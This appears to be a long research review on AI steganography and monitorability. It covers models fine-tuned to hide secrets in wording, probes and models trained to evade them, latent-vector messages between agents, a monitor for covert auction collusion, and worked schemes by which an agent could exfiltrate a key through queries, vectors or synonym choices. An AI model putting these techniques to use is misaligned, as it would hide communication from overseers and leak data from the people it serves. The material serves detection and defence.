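An organisation can sign and recompute every vector in its database and still lose data through the text its language model writes. Suppose a bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers to avoid sending customer data to an outside provider. If someone tampered with the model beforehand, it could take a password that appears in its prompt and encode it in the wording of a press release. Once the bank published the release on its website, anyone who knew the code could recover the password.

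Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can teach a model to hide a secret in visible text through its choices between suitable words. The token embeddings (the vectors in the model's lookup table) serve only as the key for decoding it. Checking those vectors reveals nothing, because the training leaves them unchanged.

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuned models can transmit 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy, or over 97% if the receiver takes a majority vote across three outputs. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) found that a classifier could learn to read TrojanStego's code perfectly without the key, but that a code based on token embeddings was much harder to crack. The second paper therefore looked for other signs of a leak in the output's statistics and the model's hidden states.

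### Harmless training also changes the output

A monitor could compare the suspicious model's output with that of the base model, the version before fine-tuning. Cachin's definition similarly measures security by how far hidden messages shift the distribution of clean text. But harmless fine-tuning also shifts this distribution. If the bank trains a model to write plain English, the model will write "start" where the base model would have written "commence", and the comparison will register many such changes even though there is no hidden message.

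Westphal and colleagues measured the divergence between fine-tuned and base models on 20 prompts. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. Both measures rose, but the researchers judged the increases typical of heavy fine-tuning. They based that judgment on a range from earlier research, not on harmless models trained on the same prompts.

A loss of general ability may be easier to notice. Models trained only to leak secrets scored 9 to 33 percentage points lower on average across four standard tests. When a quarter of the training examples were ordinary instructions, the loss fell to 3 to 7 points for models trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. An operator could easily attribute a loss that small to ordinary fine-tuning.

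### Can a model hide ten bits per token?

The models in these experiments hid one bit per token. Westphal and colleagues argue that a model could hide far more while its output stays within the normal range, and support this with a bound on the divergence.

Suppose the code divides the vocabulary into *n* groups, each equally likely to be the one the message requires. Each token then carries log₂ *n* bits. The model always writes its most likely token, so a token from the required group has to become the most likely one. If P is the base model's distribution over the next token and Q the altered one, the average divergence satisfies

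D(Q ‖ P) ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n* · average of ln(1/Z), where Z = (*k* + 1)·*r* + *u*

The smallest sufficient change gives the required token and the *k* tokens that were more probable the same probability. Here *r* is the geometric mean of the original probabilities of those *k* + 1 tokens, and *u* is the total probability of all the others.

In the paper's example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the required token has 0.3, and the rest share 0.2:

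*r* = √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.3873

Z ≈ 2 × 0.3873 + 0.2 = 0.9746

ln(1/Z) ≈ 0.026 nats

With 1,024 groups, each token carries 10 bits, and the bound is still about 0.026 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Westphal and colleagues call this much lower than expected during fine-tuning.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes that the required token is always the second most likely. That is reasonable with two groups. When the most likely token is in the wrong group, the next one is in the right group about half the time. With 1,024 groups, this happens only about once in a thousand times, so the required token usually comes from the remaining 0.2. If 1,000 tokens share that probability equally, each has 0.0002, and the same formula gives

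*r* = (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.0002)^(1/3) ≈ 0.031

Z ≈ 3 × 0.031 + 0.2 ≈ 0.293

ln(1/Z) ≈ 1.2 nats

Over 32 tokens, the divergence adds up to about 39 nats, nearly 50 times the original 0.8. This would give a monitor with access to both models' probabilities much more evidence.

A second bound has a similar weakness. Westphal and colleagues prove that perplexity must be at least 2^((*n* − 1)/*n*), which never exceeds 2 however many bits each token carries. But this bound applies to the leaking model's perplexity when predicting the base model's most probable token. A monitor would instead run the base model on the suspicious text, as Westphal and colleagues did in their experiments. If the base model gave every token in that text a probability of 0.0002, the perplexity measured this way would be 5,000.

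The experiments therefore suggest that one bit per token can pass for ordinary fine-tuning, but the example does not show that ten bits can.

### Looking for the secret in the hidden states

A language model computes each token from its hidden states, so a secret that reaches the text must pass through them. Westphal and colleagues tried to recover the secret from the hidden states with probes, small models trained to extract a particular piece of information.

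They gave each language model 1,000 prompts. Each prompt combined a generic instruction, such as to write a short story, with a different four-letter secret in plain view. The model wrote 32 tokens, and the researchers recorded the hidden states at all 32 positions in four evenly spaced layers. They trained the probes on 800 of the samples and tested them on the other 200. There were two kinds:

- **Bit probes** predict whether the token at a given position should stand for 0 or 1. There is one for each of the 32 positions in each layer. To train them, the defender has to know how the attacker turns a secret into bits.
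- **Embedding probes** take the hidden states at all 32 positions together and predict a compressed version of the token embeddings of the secret's four letters. The score is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the correct vector. The defender doesn't need to know the code.

A good score alone doesn't show that a model was trained to leak the secret. The secret is in the prompt, so the hidden states of a model without that training may also contain traces of it. Some bits are also easy to guess, because the standard character codes for lowercase letters all begin with the same three bits. Westphal and colleagues therefore ran the same test on the base model and looked for a difference between the two scores.

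In the middle layers, the bit probes were about equally accurate on fine-tuned and base models. In the final layer, their accuracy was mostly 95% to 100% on the fine-tuned models and about 60% on the base models. The exception was a code that used embeddings both to turn the secret into bits and to choose the words.

High accuracy in the final layer is expected because the model is about to write a token that carries the bit. A defender who knew the whole code could read the bit from the text. The embedding probes are more useful in practice, and they also scored higher on the fine-tuned models, though the gap was smaller.

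The signal persisted when training included ordinary instructions. Bit accuracy was at least 96% in 15 of 16 configurations, and embedding probes beat the base model in all 16. In one configuration of Llama-3.1-8B, cosine similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.51.

### When the output doesn't reveal the secret

Westphal and colleagues also scrambled the hidden bits so that a receiver could not decode the secret from the text. They then tested whether the probes would still detect signs of a leak inside the model.

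The bit probes succeeded in three of eight scenarios, with 97% to 99% accuracy, compared with 64% to 67% for the base models. In the other five, the fine-tuned models' scores were too close to the base models' to tell them apart. The embedding probes did better, but failed on the version of Ministral-8B in which fine-tuning had changed every parameter. In one scenario, that version's cosine similarity was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the base model.

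This control is less strict than it sounds. The scrambling depends only on the secret and the key, so someone with the key could test all 456,976 four-letter secrets. The text may still identify the secret almost uniquely, and if it does, we should expect traces of the secret in the hidden states.

The fully fine-tuned Ministral-8B also gave a less clear signal in the main tests, although it leaked complete secrets more often than the other 8-billion-parameter models on prompts like those in its training data. The versions trained on Wikipedia passages leaked much less often on unfamiliar prompts. This may partly explain the weak signal, because the probe tests used unfamiliar instructions. The fully fine-tuned model would probably have attracted attention in other ways, because its text was noticeably worse and it lost 20 to 25 points on the standard tests even with mixed training.

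### What the defender needs

Both kinds of probe require access to hidden states, a clean copy of the base model and a set of known test secrets. The bank could access the hidden states because it runs the model itself. But the comparison with the base model loses its value if the bank doesn't know which model the attacker started from, or if the attacker had already tampered with that model.

The test secrets also have to trigger the leak. The instructions in the probe tests were new to the models, but the secrets appeared in the same format as in training, after a label such as "secret:". A defender, such as a bank, wouldn't know that format and might find nothing if it tested a model with the wrong kind of prompt. Models trained on TrojanStego's prompts leaked at most 5% of secrets when they received summarisation requests in another format.

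A more serious gap is that Westphal and colleagues compared the leaking models only with base models. Harmless fine-tuning on prompts full of names and account numbers might also make those details easier to read from the hidden states, in which case the probes would flag a model that leaks nothing.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoor, they also trained a harmless model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results looked like detections when the backdoored models were compared with the base model, but comparison with the harmless models showed that neither was.

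One of these came from a method that ranks every token by how strongly the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to it. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless model. The method can identify tokens the model learned to respond to, but it can't show what the model does in response. It might still help the bank guess which labels set off a leak, and the bank could then use those labels in a probe test. This combination appears to be untested.

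### Models trained to avoid the probes

Westphal and colleagues warned that future training methods might evade linear probes. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, confirmed this on five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers began with models that leaked four-character secrets but had not been trained to evade probes. They used a linear embedding probe and a small neural network that did the same task. They set a threshold that the base model would exceed only 5% of the time, and flagged a model only if it exceeded the threshold in every layer they checked. Each of the five models was flagged by at least one probe. The linear probe missed Qwen3-14B, and the neural network missed Llama-3.1-8B.

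After further training to evade the linear probe, the models still leaked 58% to 79% of secrets in full, but neither the linear probe nor the neural network flagged any of them. That training did not use the neural network, so the evasion was not specific to one probe.

A different set of test prompts restored detection. The researchers replaced the varied prompts with 2,000 versions of a single sentence, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", each with its own secret. Both probes could then distinguish all five models from their base models. The models still leaked 52% to 77% of secrets in this test.

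A small example shows why similar prompts help a probe. Suppose a hidden state holds one bit, which is 1 if a secret bit differs from a bit determined by the prompt's wording, and 0 if they match. If the wording varies at random, the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so a probe learns nothing from it. If the prompts are similar enough that the wording bit is always 0, the hidden bit equals the secret bit.

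The researchers prove a general version. They divide the hidden state into one part that reflects only the wording of the prompt and another that contains everything else, including the content. The information about the secret in the second part is at least

H(S) − η − δ,

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret once the content is known, η is the variation in wording that remains, and δ is the uncertainty left for the receiver. A random secret of four printable characters has about 26 bits. If η is 10 bits and δ is 1 bit, at least 15 bits must be present in the second part. Real hidden states may not divide so neatly, and a simple probe may fail to read information that is there.

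However, the prompts should differ in more than the secret. When only the secret varied, the probes could also read a lot about it from the base models. The monitor therefore has to run the same prompts on the base model and look for a difference.

This study also included no harmlessly fine-tuned models. Its 5% false-positive rate applies to unmodified base models, and the rate for ordinary fine-tuned ones is unknown. The researchers also did not test models trained to withstand the near-identical prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues similarly found that no single method withstood both of the evasion strategies they tried with backdoors.

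### When only the text is available

Customers of a commercial model usually can't see its hidden states, so they must rely on its output. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested how well a detector can find hidden messages using only the text. They took 104 responses from two language models and made versions that contained hidden messages. One method hid a bit in every token, and another hid one to four bits per response in the choice of synonyms. The detector relied mainly on the probabilities that two other language models assigned to the words.

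The detector's AUC was 0.986 for messages with one bit per token and 0.725 for messages hidden in synonyms. At a threshold that flagged one of the 104 clean responses, it caught 51 of the 104 messages with one bit per token and one of the 104 hidden in synonyms.

Output statistics can therefore work quite well against a payload of one bit per token. But Dimgba and Williams hid the messages during or after generation, without fine-tuning the models. The clean and altered texts came from the same models, so the detector didn't have to distinguish a hidden message from the effects of harmless training.

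In other cases, the text may contain nothing a monitor can detect. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) proves that a sender who controls how a model samples its words can hide messages with zero divergence from normal output. The steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues propose could in principle reveal such a message, because it measures how much the message helps the receiver. But the monitor has to observe what the receiver does, and the bank can't observe an unknown reader of its press releases.

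Rewriting the text can remove a hidden message even if no one has detected it. Dimgba and Williams had a small language model rewrite responses while preserving their meaning. They compared rewriting every response with rewriting only those that the detector flagged. For each kind of message, the table shows how many of the 104 messages the receiver could no longer fully recover.

| Responses rewritten | One bit per token | Synonyms | Clean responses rewritten |
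|---|---|---|---|
| All | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Flagged at a sensitive threshold | 104 | 72 | 35 |
| Flagged at a strict threshold | 51 | 1 | 1 |

Part of a message can get through even when the receiver can't recover all of it. But for messages with one bit per token, only about half of the bits the receiver still extracted after rewriting were correct, which is no better than guessing.

Rewriting everything is the safer choice for the bank's press releases, as long as someone checks that the facts and figures are still right. It should also disrupt a code learned through fine-tuning, which depends on the exact words, but Dimgba and Williams did not test this. The bank would need a second, trusted model for the rewriting, and should give it only the draft, because a model that never sees the password can't leak it.

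## Agents that send each other vectors instead of text

Rewriting can remove a hidden message only if the message is in text. Researchers have built systems in which one language model passes its internal vectors directly to another instead of sending text, so there is no text to rewrite or inspect. These vectors are called a latent message.

Sending vectors is attractive mainly because it is faster. An agent that writes out a plan has to generate it token by token, and the next agent has to read it all again. Vectors can also hold more detail. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,000 for a hidden state. The 40,000 bits are the size of the vector, and a receiver can probably use far fewer. Crammed vectors, for example, conveyed only about 7% of their nominal size, which is still hundreds of times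 more than a token holds.

Latent messages can also be very large, so agents that use them may move far more data even though they generate less text. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), a study of tampering with such messages, measured an average of 279 megabytes per example.

### Interlat

Du and colleagues' system, Interlat, has a sender that plans and a receiver that acts:

1. The sender writes a plan, and the software saves the last-layer hidden state behind each token.
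2. A small trained network, the adapter, adjusts these vectors for the receiver.
3. The software inserts them into the receiver's input in place of the written plan.
4. The receiver chooses its actions.

In this version, the sender still has to write out the whole plan. Du and colleagues trained a faster sender that doesn't generate words. It feeds each hidden state back into itself as the next input and sends as few as eight vectors.

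Interlat was tested on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 20 steps per task. The table gives success rates for a receiving agent based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| What the receiver gets | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for the full plan | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Eight vectors from the trained sender | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| The plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
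| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |

The eight-vector message took 0.20 seconds to produce, compared with 9.19 seconds for the full one, but in new settings it did no better than sending nothing. The 24-fold speedup in the paper's abstract is for a version that took 0.39 seconds.

The last row suggests that the receiver uses the content of the message, since vectors from the wrong task removed the whole benefit. But Du and colleagues trained the receiver to respond differently to right and wrong messages, so other systems may not behave the same way. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Interlat scored 36.9%, slightly below the 38.4% of a single model trained on written reasoning.

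### LatentMAS

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a method that needs no training. Its agents pass each other their KV caches. For every token it reads, a language model computes a key vector and a value vector at each layer, which it uses to draw information from that token when it processes later ones. Language models already store these vectors in a KV cache so that they don't have to compute them again.

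In the simplest arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work one after another:

1. The planner reads the question and computes a hidden state.
2. A fixed matrix converts that state into a form the model accepts as input, and the model reads it as if it were the next token. The planner repeats this for perhaps 40 steps without writing a word.
3. The software copies the planner's cache, which covers both the question and these "latent thoughts".
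4. It places the copy in front of the critic's own cache, and the critic continues from there.
5. The refiner does the same, and the solver writes the answer as text.

Across nine benchmarks, this arrangement generated 70.8% fewer tokens than the same four agents communicating in text, and ran about four times as fast. Accuracy was 14.6% higher than for a single model but only 2.8% higher than for the agents using text. The 2.8% is probably a relative gain, because the gains in the paper's tables for Qwen3 models average about 1.5 percentage points. On a 30-question mathematics exam, the reported gain of 3.4 points amounts to one more correct answer.

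As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a commercial product whose agents communicate this way. Du and colleagues note that their method needs hidden states, which closed commercial models don't provide. The experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. But a company that runs its own models can access their hidden states, and outsiders might not notice if it adopted latent messages.

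### Unreadable messages and secret ones

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a monitor is often an AI model that reviews another agent's actions and written reasoning. With LatentMAS, such a monitor would see the question, the solver's text and the final answer, but nothing that the planner, critic and refiner passed on.

Messages sent as vectors aren't secret in the sense of the prisoners' problem, because the operator built the channel, knows when agents use it and can record every vector. But the messages are hard to read. Most of them presumably contain ordinary work on the task. An agent could still hide something in them, and the operator would be much less likely to notice it than in text.

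The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents write final answers and justifications in text, so that people can check them, and use vectors for everything in between. An investigator who wants to know how the agents reached an answer would still lack a text record of their messages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends preferring models that have to reason in text until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

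*When Latent Agents Lie* tests a cryptographic check that detects whether someone has changed a cache after the sender handed it over, and *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark for the same purpose. Like a VectorPin signature, such a check can't reveal what the sender originally put in the message.

### Swapping one message for another

Better accuracy doesn't prove that a latent message conveyed anything, because the extra vectors might affect the receiver whatever they contain. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this on LatentMAS by changing only the message. The receiver got the correct message, a message about another question of similar length, a message it had generated itself with the same amount of computation, or no message.

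They define five measures:

- Positive signaling: how much the message reveals about the sender, such as whether its own answer is correct.
- Positive listening: how much the receiver's predictions change when it gets the message instead of nothing.
- Causal influence of communication: how much they change when it gets the correct message instead of one about another question.
- Content-attributable gain: the difference in accuracy between those two messages.
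- Self-substitution gap: the difference in accuracy between the sender's message and the receiver's own.

The content-attributable gain separates the effect of the content from that of having any message at all:

overall effect = (accuracy with another question's message − accuracy with none) + content-attributable gain

Zhang and Emu tested two sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The table gives the effects in percentage points.

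| Benchmark and model | Overall effect | Effect of another question's message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

The messages' content clearly helped in two of the six cases, both with the smaller 4B model. On GSM8K, this benefit doesn't show in the 4B model's overall result, because receiving any message hurt about as much as the correct content helped. On MATH-500, a message about the wrong problem produced most of the 8B model's gain.

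Useful content also doesn't have to come from another agent. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver did slightly better with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference could be due to chance. But on MATH-500, the 8B receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own.

Each benchmark had only 40 to 100 questions per model, and the MATH-500 tests ran only once, so a 10-point gain for the 8B model is a net four questions. None of the results was precise enough to show that the content made practically no difference.

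The size of the change in the receiver's predictions was a poor guide to accuracy. Some messages strongly affected the first token without improving the answers, and on MATH-500 accuracy rose even in runs where the first token hardly changed. A monitor that measures only how strongly an agent reacts to a message would therefore provide little information about how the message affects the accuracy of the agent's answers.

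### When the receiver lacks a fact

In most benchmarks, the receiver can solve the problem without the sender's help, but in covert communication the receiver needs a fact that only the sender has. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested both situations in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*

In one test, the sender saw four pairs of invented words, and the receiver was given one word and had to name its partner. With the correct cache from LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache about irrelevant pairs, it got 23% to 25% right, about the same as guessing among four options. With the cache from another question, it got about 11% right, because it usually gave the answer that matched that cache.

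Swapping caches between questions made almost no difference on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on GSM8K with either cache. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. A system can therefore transmit a private fact perfectly even if the content of its messages doesn't improve its score on a standard benchmark.

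Cheng and colleagues conclude that the cache's content added less than 2.8 points in all seven Qwen3 tests. That limit is too loose to rule out the gains that Zou and colleagues reported for the same models and benchmarks, all of which were smaller. The individual results are often more precise. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the 90% confidence interval runs from −1.0 to +1.0, which excludes the reported gain of 1.5 points. For the 4B model on GSM8K, the correct cache improved the score by 1.5 points. Zhang and Emu found a gain of 5.2 points, but they used 100 questions rather than 500.

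How much information gets through also depends on the channel's design. With KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, accuracy in the invented-word test was about 9 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one. C2C, which translates the cache for a different model, showed no detectable transfer of the private facts.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar swaps on diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Each message was four vectors of 128 numbers, or 1,024 bytes in total. A network trained for each task produced the message, and the agents never saw each other's text.

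| Task | No message | Correct message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of invented facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Requesting a code and getting it back | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions with the evidence split | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

Content mattered much more here than in Zhang and Emu's audit, mainly because each agent lacked information that the other had. For the science questions, Gazzaev and colleagues report a content effect of 34 points, the difference between the receiver's scores with the correct message and with the wrong one. Only about 8 of those points come from the correct message improving on no message, and the other 26 come from the wrong message misleading the receiver.

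Changing a fact on the sender's side of the first task also steered the receiver, which chose the answer that matched the new fact 72.9% of the time. Timing mattered too. A single late exchange raised accuracy on the science questions to 87.8%, but failed on the code task, where one agent has to know the request before it can look up the reply. A monitor that samples only some of the exchanges could miss the one that affects the result.

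### A monitor for the private channel

Swapping messages can also help detect collusion. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called Verifiable Latent Alignments for platforms that host AI agents. It records each latent message with the receiver's next public action, so an investigator can tell which message came before which action.

The researchers tested it in a simulated auction where some bidders secretly cooperated to keep prices low. In the covert condition, they replaced the sender's normal vector with a fixed signal prepared in advance to encourage low bids. They also told the receiver to expect a private message and work out its intent. The signal raised the share of low bids by 56 to 63 percentage points with three of the four language models, and by 17 points with Vicuna-7B.

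The monitor learns only from normal traffic and applies three tests in order:

1. It measures how far the vectors are from normal ones in the same context, averaging the squared distance over all their entries.
2. It compares the receiver's likely bids with those in a matched case where the platform blocked the message. If no such case exists, it uses one with a normal message or with bidders acting independently.
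3. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector down into a small number of learned features, checks for features that are rare or absent in normal traffic.

For the second test, let *p* be the distribution of bids with the suspicious message and *q* the distribution without it. The score is

influence = max(0, average bid under *q* − average bid under *p*) + 5 · D(*p* ‖ *q*)

Suppose a bidder would offer 100 or 110 credits with equal probability, and the message raises the probability of the lower bid to 90%. The average bid falls from 105 to 101, which contributes 4. The divergence is about 0.37 nats, which contributes another 1.8, for a total of 5.8.

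The three tests together had an average AUC of 0.993 when both agents used the same language model and 0.854 when they used different ones. But these figures combine latent collusion with a condition in which the bidders colluded in text and their latent messages were normal, so they don't measure how well the monitor detects covert vectors alone.

A second experiment counted only latent collusion, in auctions with 25 to 100 bidders. The overall AUC was between 0.917 and 1.000. The second test had an AUC of 1.000 in every auction. The first test, which looked for unusual vectors, had an AUC of only 0.500 to 0.667, so it was of little use by itself.

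These AUCs come from very small comparisons. Each comparison ranked one collusive case against three matched harmless ones, and Kaur and colleagues averaged over at most 12 such groups for each auction size and share of colluders. They report no separate false-alarm rate, but they set each test's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal traffic, so each test should flag about 5% of similar harmless messages. An alarm requires all three tests to flag a message, which should make false alarms rarer, but how much rarer depends on how often the tests wrongly flag the same messages. A new kind of traffic could set off many more false alarms.

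The second test also requires knowing which changes are harmful. In an auction where bidders should act independently, a message that lowers bids is suspicious. In LatentMAS, useful messages also change the receiver's behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues' invented-word test shows that the receiver can lose nearly all its accuracy when one is blocked. A monitor for a coding or research team would need some other way to distinguish harmful influence from help.

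Replacing suspicious messages with normal ones and rerunning the colluding senders under neutral instructions reduced low bids by 47.3 percentage points. It also restored the normal distribution of bids exactly, but Kaur and colleagues note that this was guaranteed because the replacements came from the same normal runs that defined the target. Telling the colluding agents to follow the rules reduced low bids by only 2 percentage points. The experiments used one fixed signal and receivers primed to act on it, so they don't show whether the monitor would detect agents that developed their own code.

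### Turning hidden states into readable text

A monitor could learn more if it could translate a latent message into words. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that appears to do this. Each agent writes a text response from the same context in which it produces its latent thoughts. People read the text, while the next agent receives the vectors.

Zou and colleagues checked the text for 100 mathematics problems by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. But the text is a second attempt at the problem, not a translation of the vectors. A hard problem could cause mistakes in both the text and the answer, and an agent hiding something in the vectors would have no reason to reveal it in the text.

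Other methods read the vectors themselves. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer open questions about another model's hidden states, whereas a probe looks for one chosen piece of information. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts the hidden states into the oracle's own computation at placeholder tokens. Researchers can check the oracle's answers when they know what text produced the hidden states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to find a concept is only weak evidence that it is absent.

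The method also discards some information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a setup in which the oracle receives the direction of each hidden state but not its original length, so it could not detect a signal hidden in the length.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need known answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Their score is

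fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (variance of the original vectors)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average vector. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score doesn't measure whether a description is true, because it only compares vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often had the right theme but invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

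The researchers therefore checked descriptions in other ways. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, one description suggested that it planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned the difference between the two descriptions into a vector and added it to the hidden state. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

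The unexplained 20% to 40% of the variance is a serious gap for monitoring. As with embedding inversion, a payload in the low-order digits would probably leave the description unchanged. The method is better suited to showing what an agent is working on, or whether it suspects it is being tested, than to recovering a hidden key.

No one appears to have published a test of activation oracles or natural language autoencoders on messages between agents. The studies of latent messages use rougher methods. Du and colleagues plotted Interlat's vectors and found that they cluster by type of task. *HyLaT* (2026), whose agents exchange both text and vectors, did the same and also examined which parts of a message the receiver attends to. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares latent reasoning with written reasoning, but within a single model.

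Applying the translators to these messages would take some work, because Anthropic's method reads hidden states from one middle-to-late layer of a model processing ordinary text. Interlat sends last-layer states, and LatentMAS sends keys and values from every layer, including those for latent thoughts that correspond to no written token. SIPIT, the search that recovers prompts from hidden states, would also fail on latent thoughts, because no token produced them. A first test could use Cheng and colleagues' invented words, since researchers know the sender's private facts in that experiment and could count how many a translator recovers from the message.

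## What monitors can see when an AI agent uses a retrieval database

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study that draws on interviews with 25 experts, notes that current AI systems are easier to oversee because they mostly store their memories and communicate in text. An agent that uses a vector database also leaves text in its queries and in any notes it files. How much a monitor can learn from that text depends on how much of the embedding process the agent controls.

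The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

### Four levels of access

Suppose an agent that handles customer complaints finds a 32-byte encryption key and tries to pass it to someone outside the company. Its options depend on its access to the database.

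| What the agent can do | Where it could hide the key | Check that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Wording and choice of queries | Query logs, and limits on who can read them |
| Submit text that a separate service embeds | Wording, selection and order of the texts | Reviewing or rewording the texts |
| Write vectors directly | Digits of the vectors | Signatures and recomputation |
| Run the embedding model itself | Digits of the vectors, or a modified model | Recomputation with a trusted copy of the model |

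An agent that can only search doesn't change the stored vectors, so checking them reveals nothing about the agent. But its queries may reach an outside company that hosts the database, and anyone who sees which documents it opens can get information from its choices. Opening one of 1,024 documents conveys 10 bits, so 26 lookups are enough to send the key. A monitor would have to compare the queries with the agent's task and ask why it needed those documents.

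An agent that writes vectors directly can fit the key into the digits of a single vector. If only a trusted embedding service can sign vectors, the database can reject the agent's vector because it has no valid signature. Recomputing the vector from its source text also works, except against data hidden within the tolerance for mismatches. Anomaly detectors would probably miss a payload this small. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warn that future AI systems might store memories as vectors instead of text. Those memories may have no source text, which would make recomputation impossible.

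An agent that runs the embedding model could also retrain it so that its normal output contains the payload. A monitor that recomputed the vectors with the agent's copy would get the same numbers and wrongly conclude that they contained no payload. The monitor therefore needs its own copy of the original model, on a machine the agent can't change. The agent also must not hold the signing key.

### Sixteen ways to write a note

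The remaining arrangement, in which the agent submits text and a separate service embeds it, looks the safest because the agent never touches a number. It can still hide information in its choice of words. Take this note, with two options in each of four places:

The customer (or client) asked for (or requested) a refund (or repayment), and support (or the help desk) approved it.

The options combine into 16 sentences with the same meaning. If the agent and a reader have agreed that the first option stands for 0 and the second for 1, each note carries

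log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

A thousand notes carry 4,000 bits (500 bytes), or about 80 words of plain English. The encryption key takes 64 notes. A one-megabyte file would take two million, so this channel suits keys and passwords much better than documents.

The vectors pass every check. The embedding service computed each vector from exactly the text it received, so the signature is valid and recomputation gives the same result. An anomaly detector flags nothing because its input is the embedding of an ordinary sentence about a refund.

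Rounding the vectors doesn't remove the hidden information, and neither does deleting the notes and keeping only their embeddings. A reader who has the vectors and the embedding model can embed all 16 versions of a note and see which one matches the stored vector. Even if two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, their vectors are about 0.14 apart. Rounding a vector of 1,536 entries to 8 bits per entry, with a range from −0.1 to 0.1, moves it by at most 0.016.

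A monitor has a better chance of detecting a hidden message by checking the agent's word choices, because a language model rarely gives equal probability to 16 sentences that a reader would find equally good. Suppose the agent normally writes "customer" in 90% of its notes and "client" in the rest. If it used that choice to encode random-looking bits, "customer" would appear in about 50 of 100 notes instead of 90, a difference far too large to be chance.

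The agent could avoid this by keeping to its normal frequencies, but each choice would then carry less information. With a 90–10 split, a choice between two words holds at most 0.47 bits, so the thousand notes hold about 235 bytes instead of 500. The agent would also have to control its word frequencies quite precisely, which is difficult for a language model that doesn't control the random sampling of its words.

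The monitor can learn the normal frequencies by giving the same model the same complaints without the key, so that its output cannot contain the key. This requires running the agent a second time, and it works only if the monitor knows which secrets to withhold.

### Rewording notes before storage

The operator can also have a second, trusted model rewrite each note before the service embeds it, which can remove a hidden message without anyone having to find it. If the rewritten sentence doesn't depend on whether the agent wrote "customer" or "client", the 4 bits are gone. Rewriting worked against nearly all the hidden messages that Dimgba and Williams tested, though those were in model responses rather than database entries.

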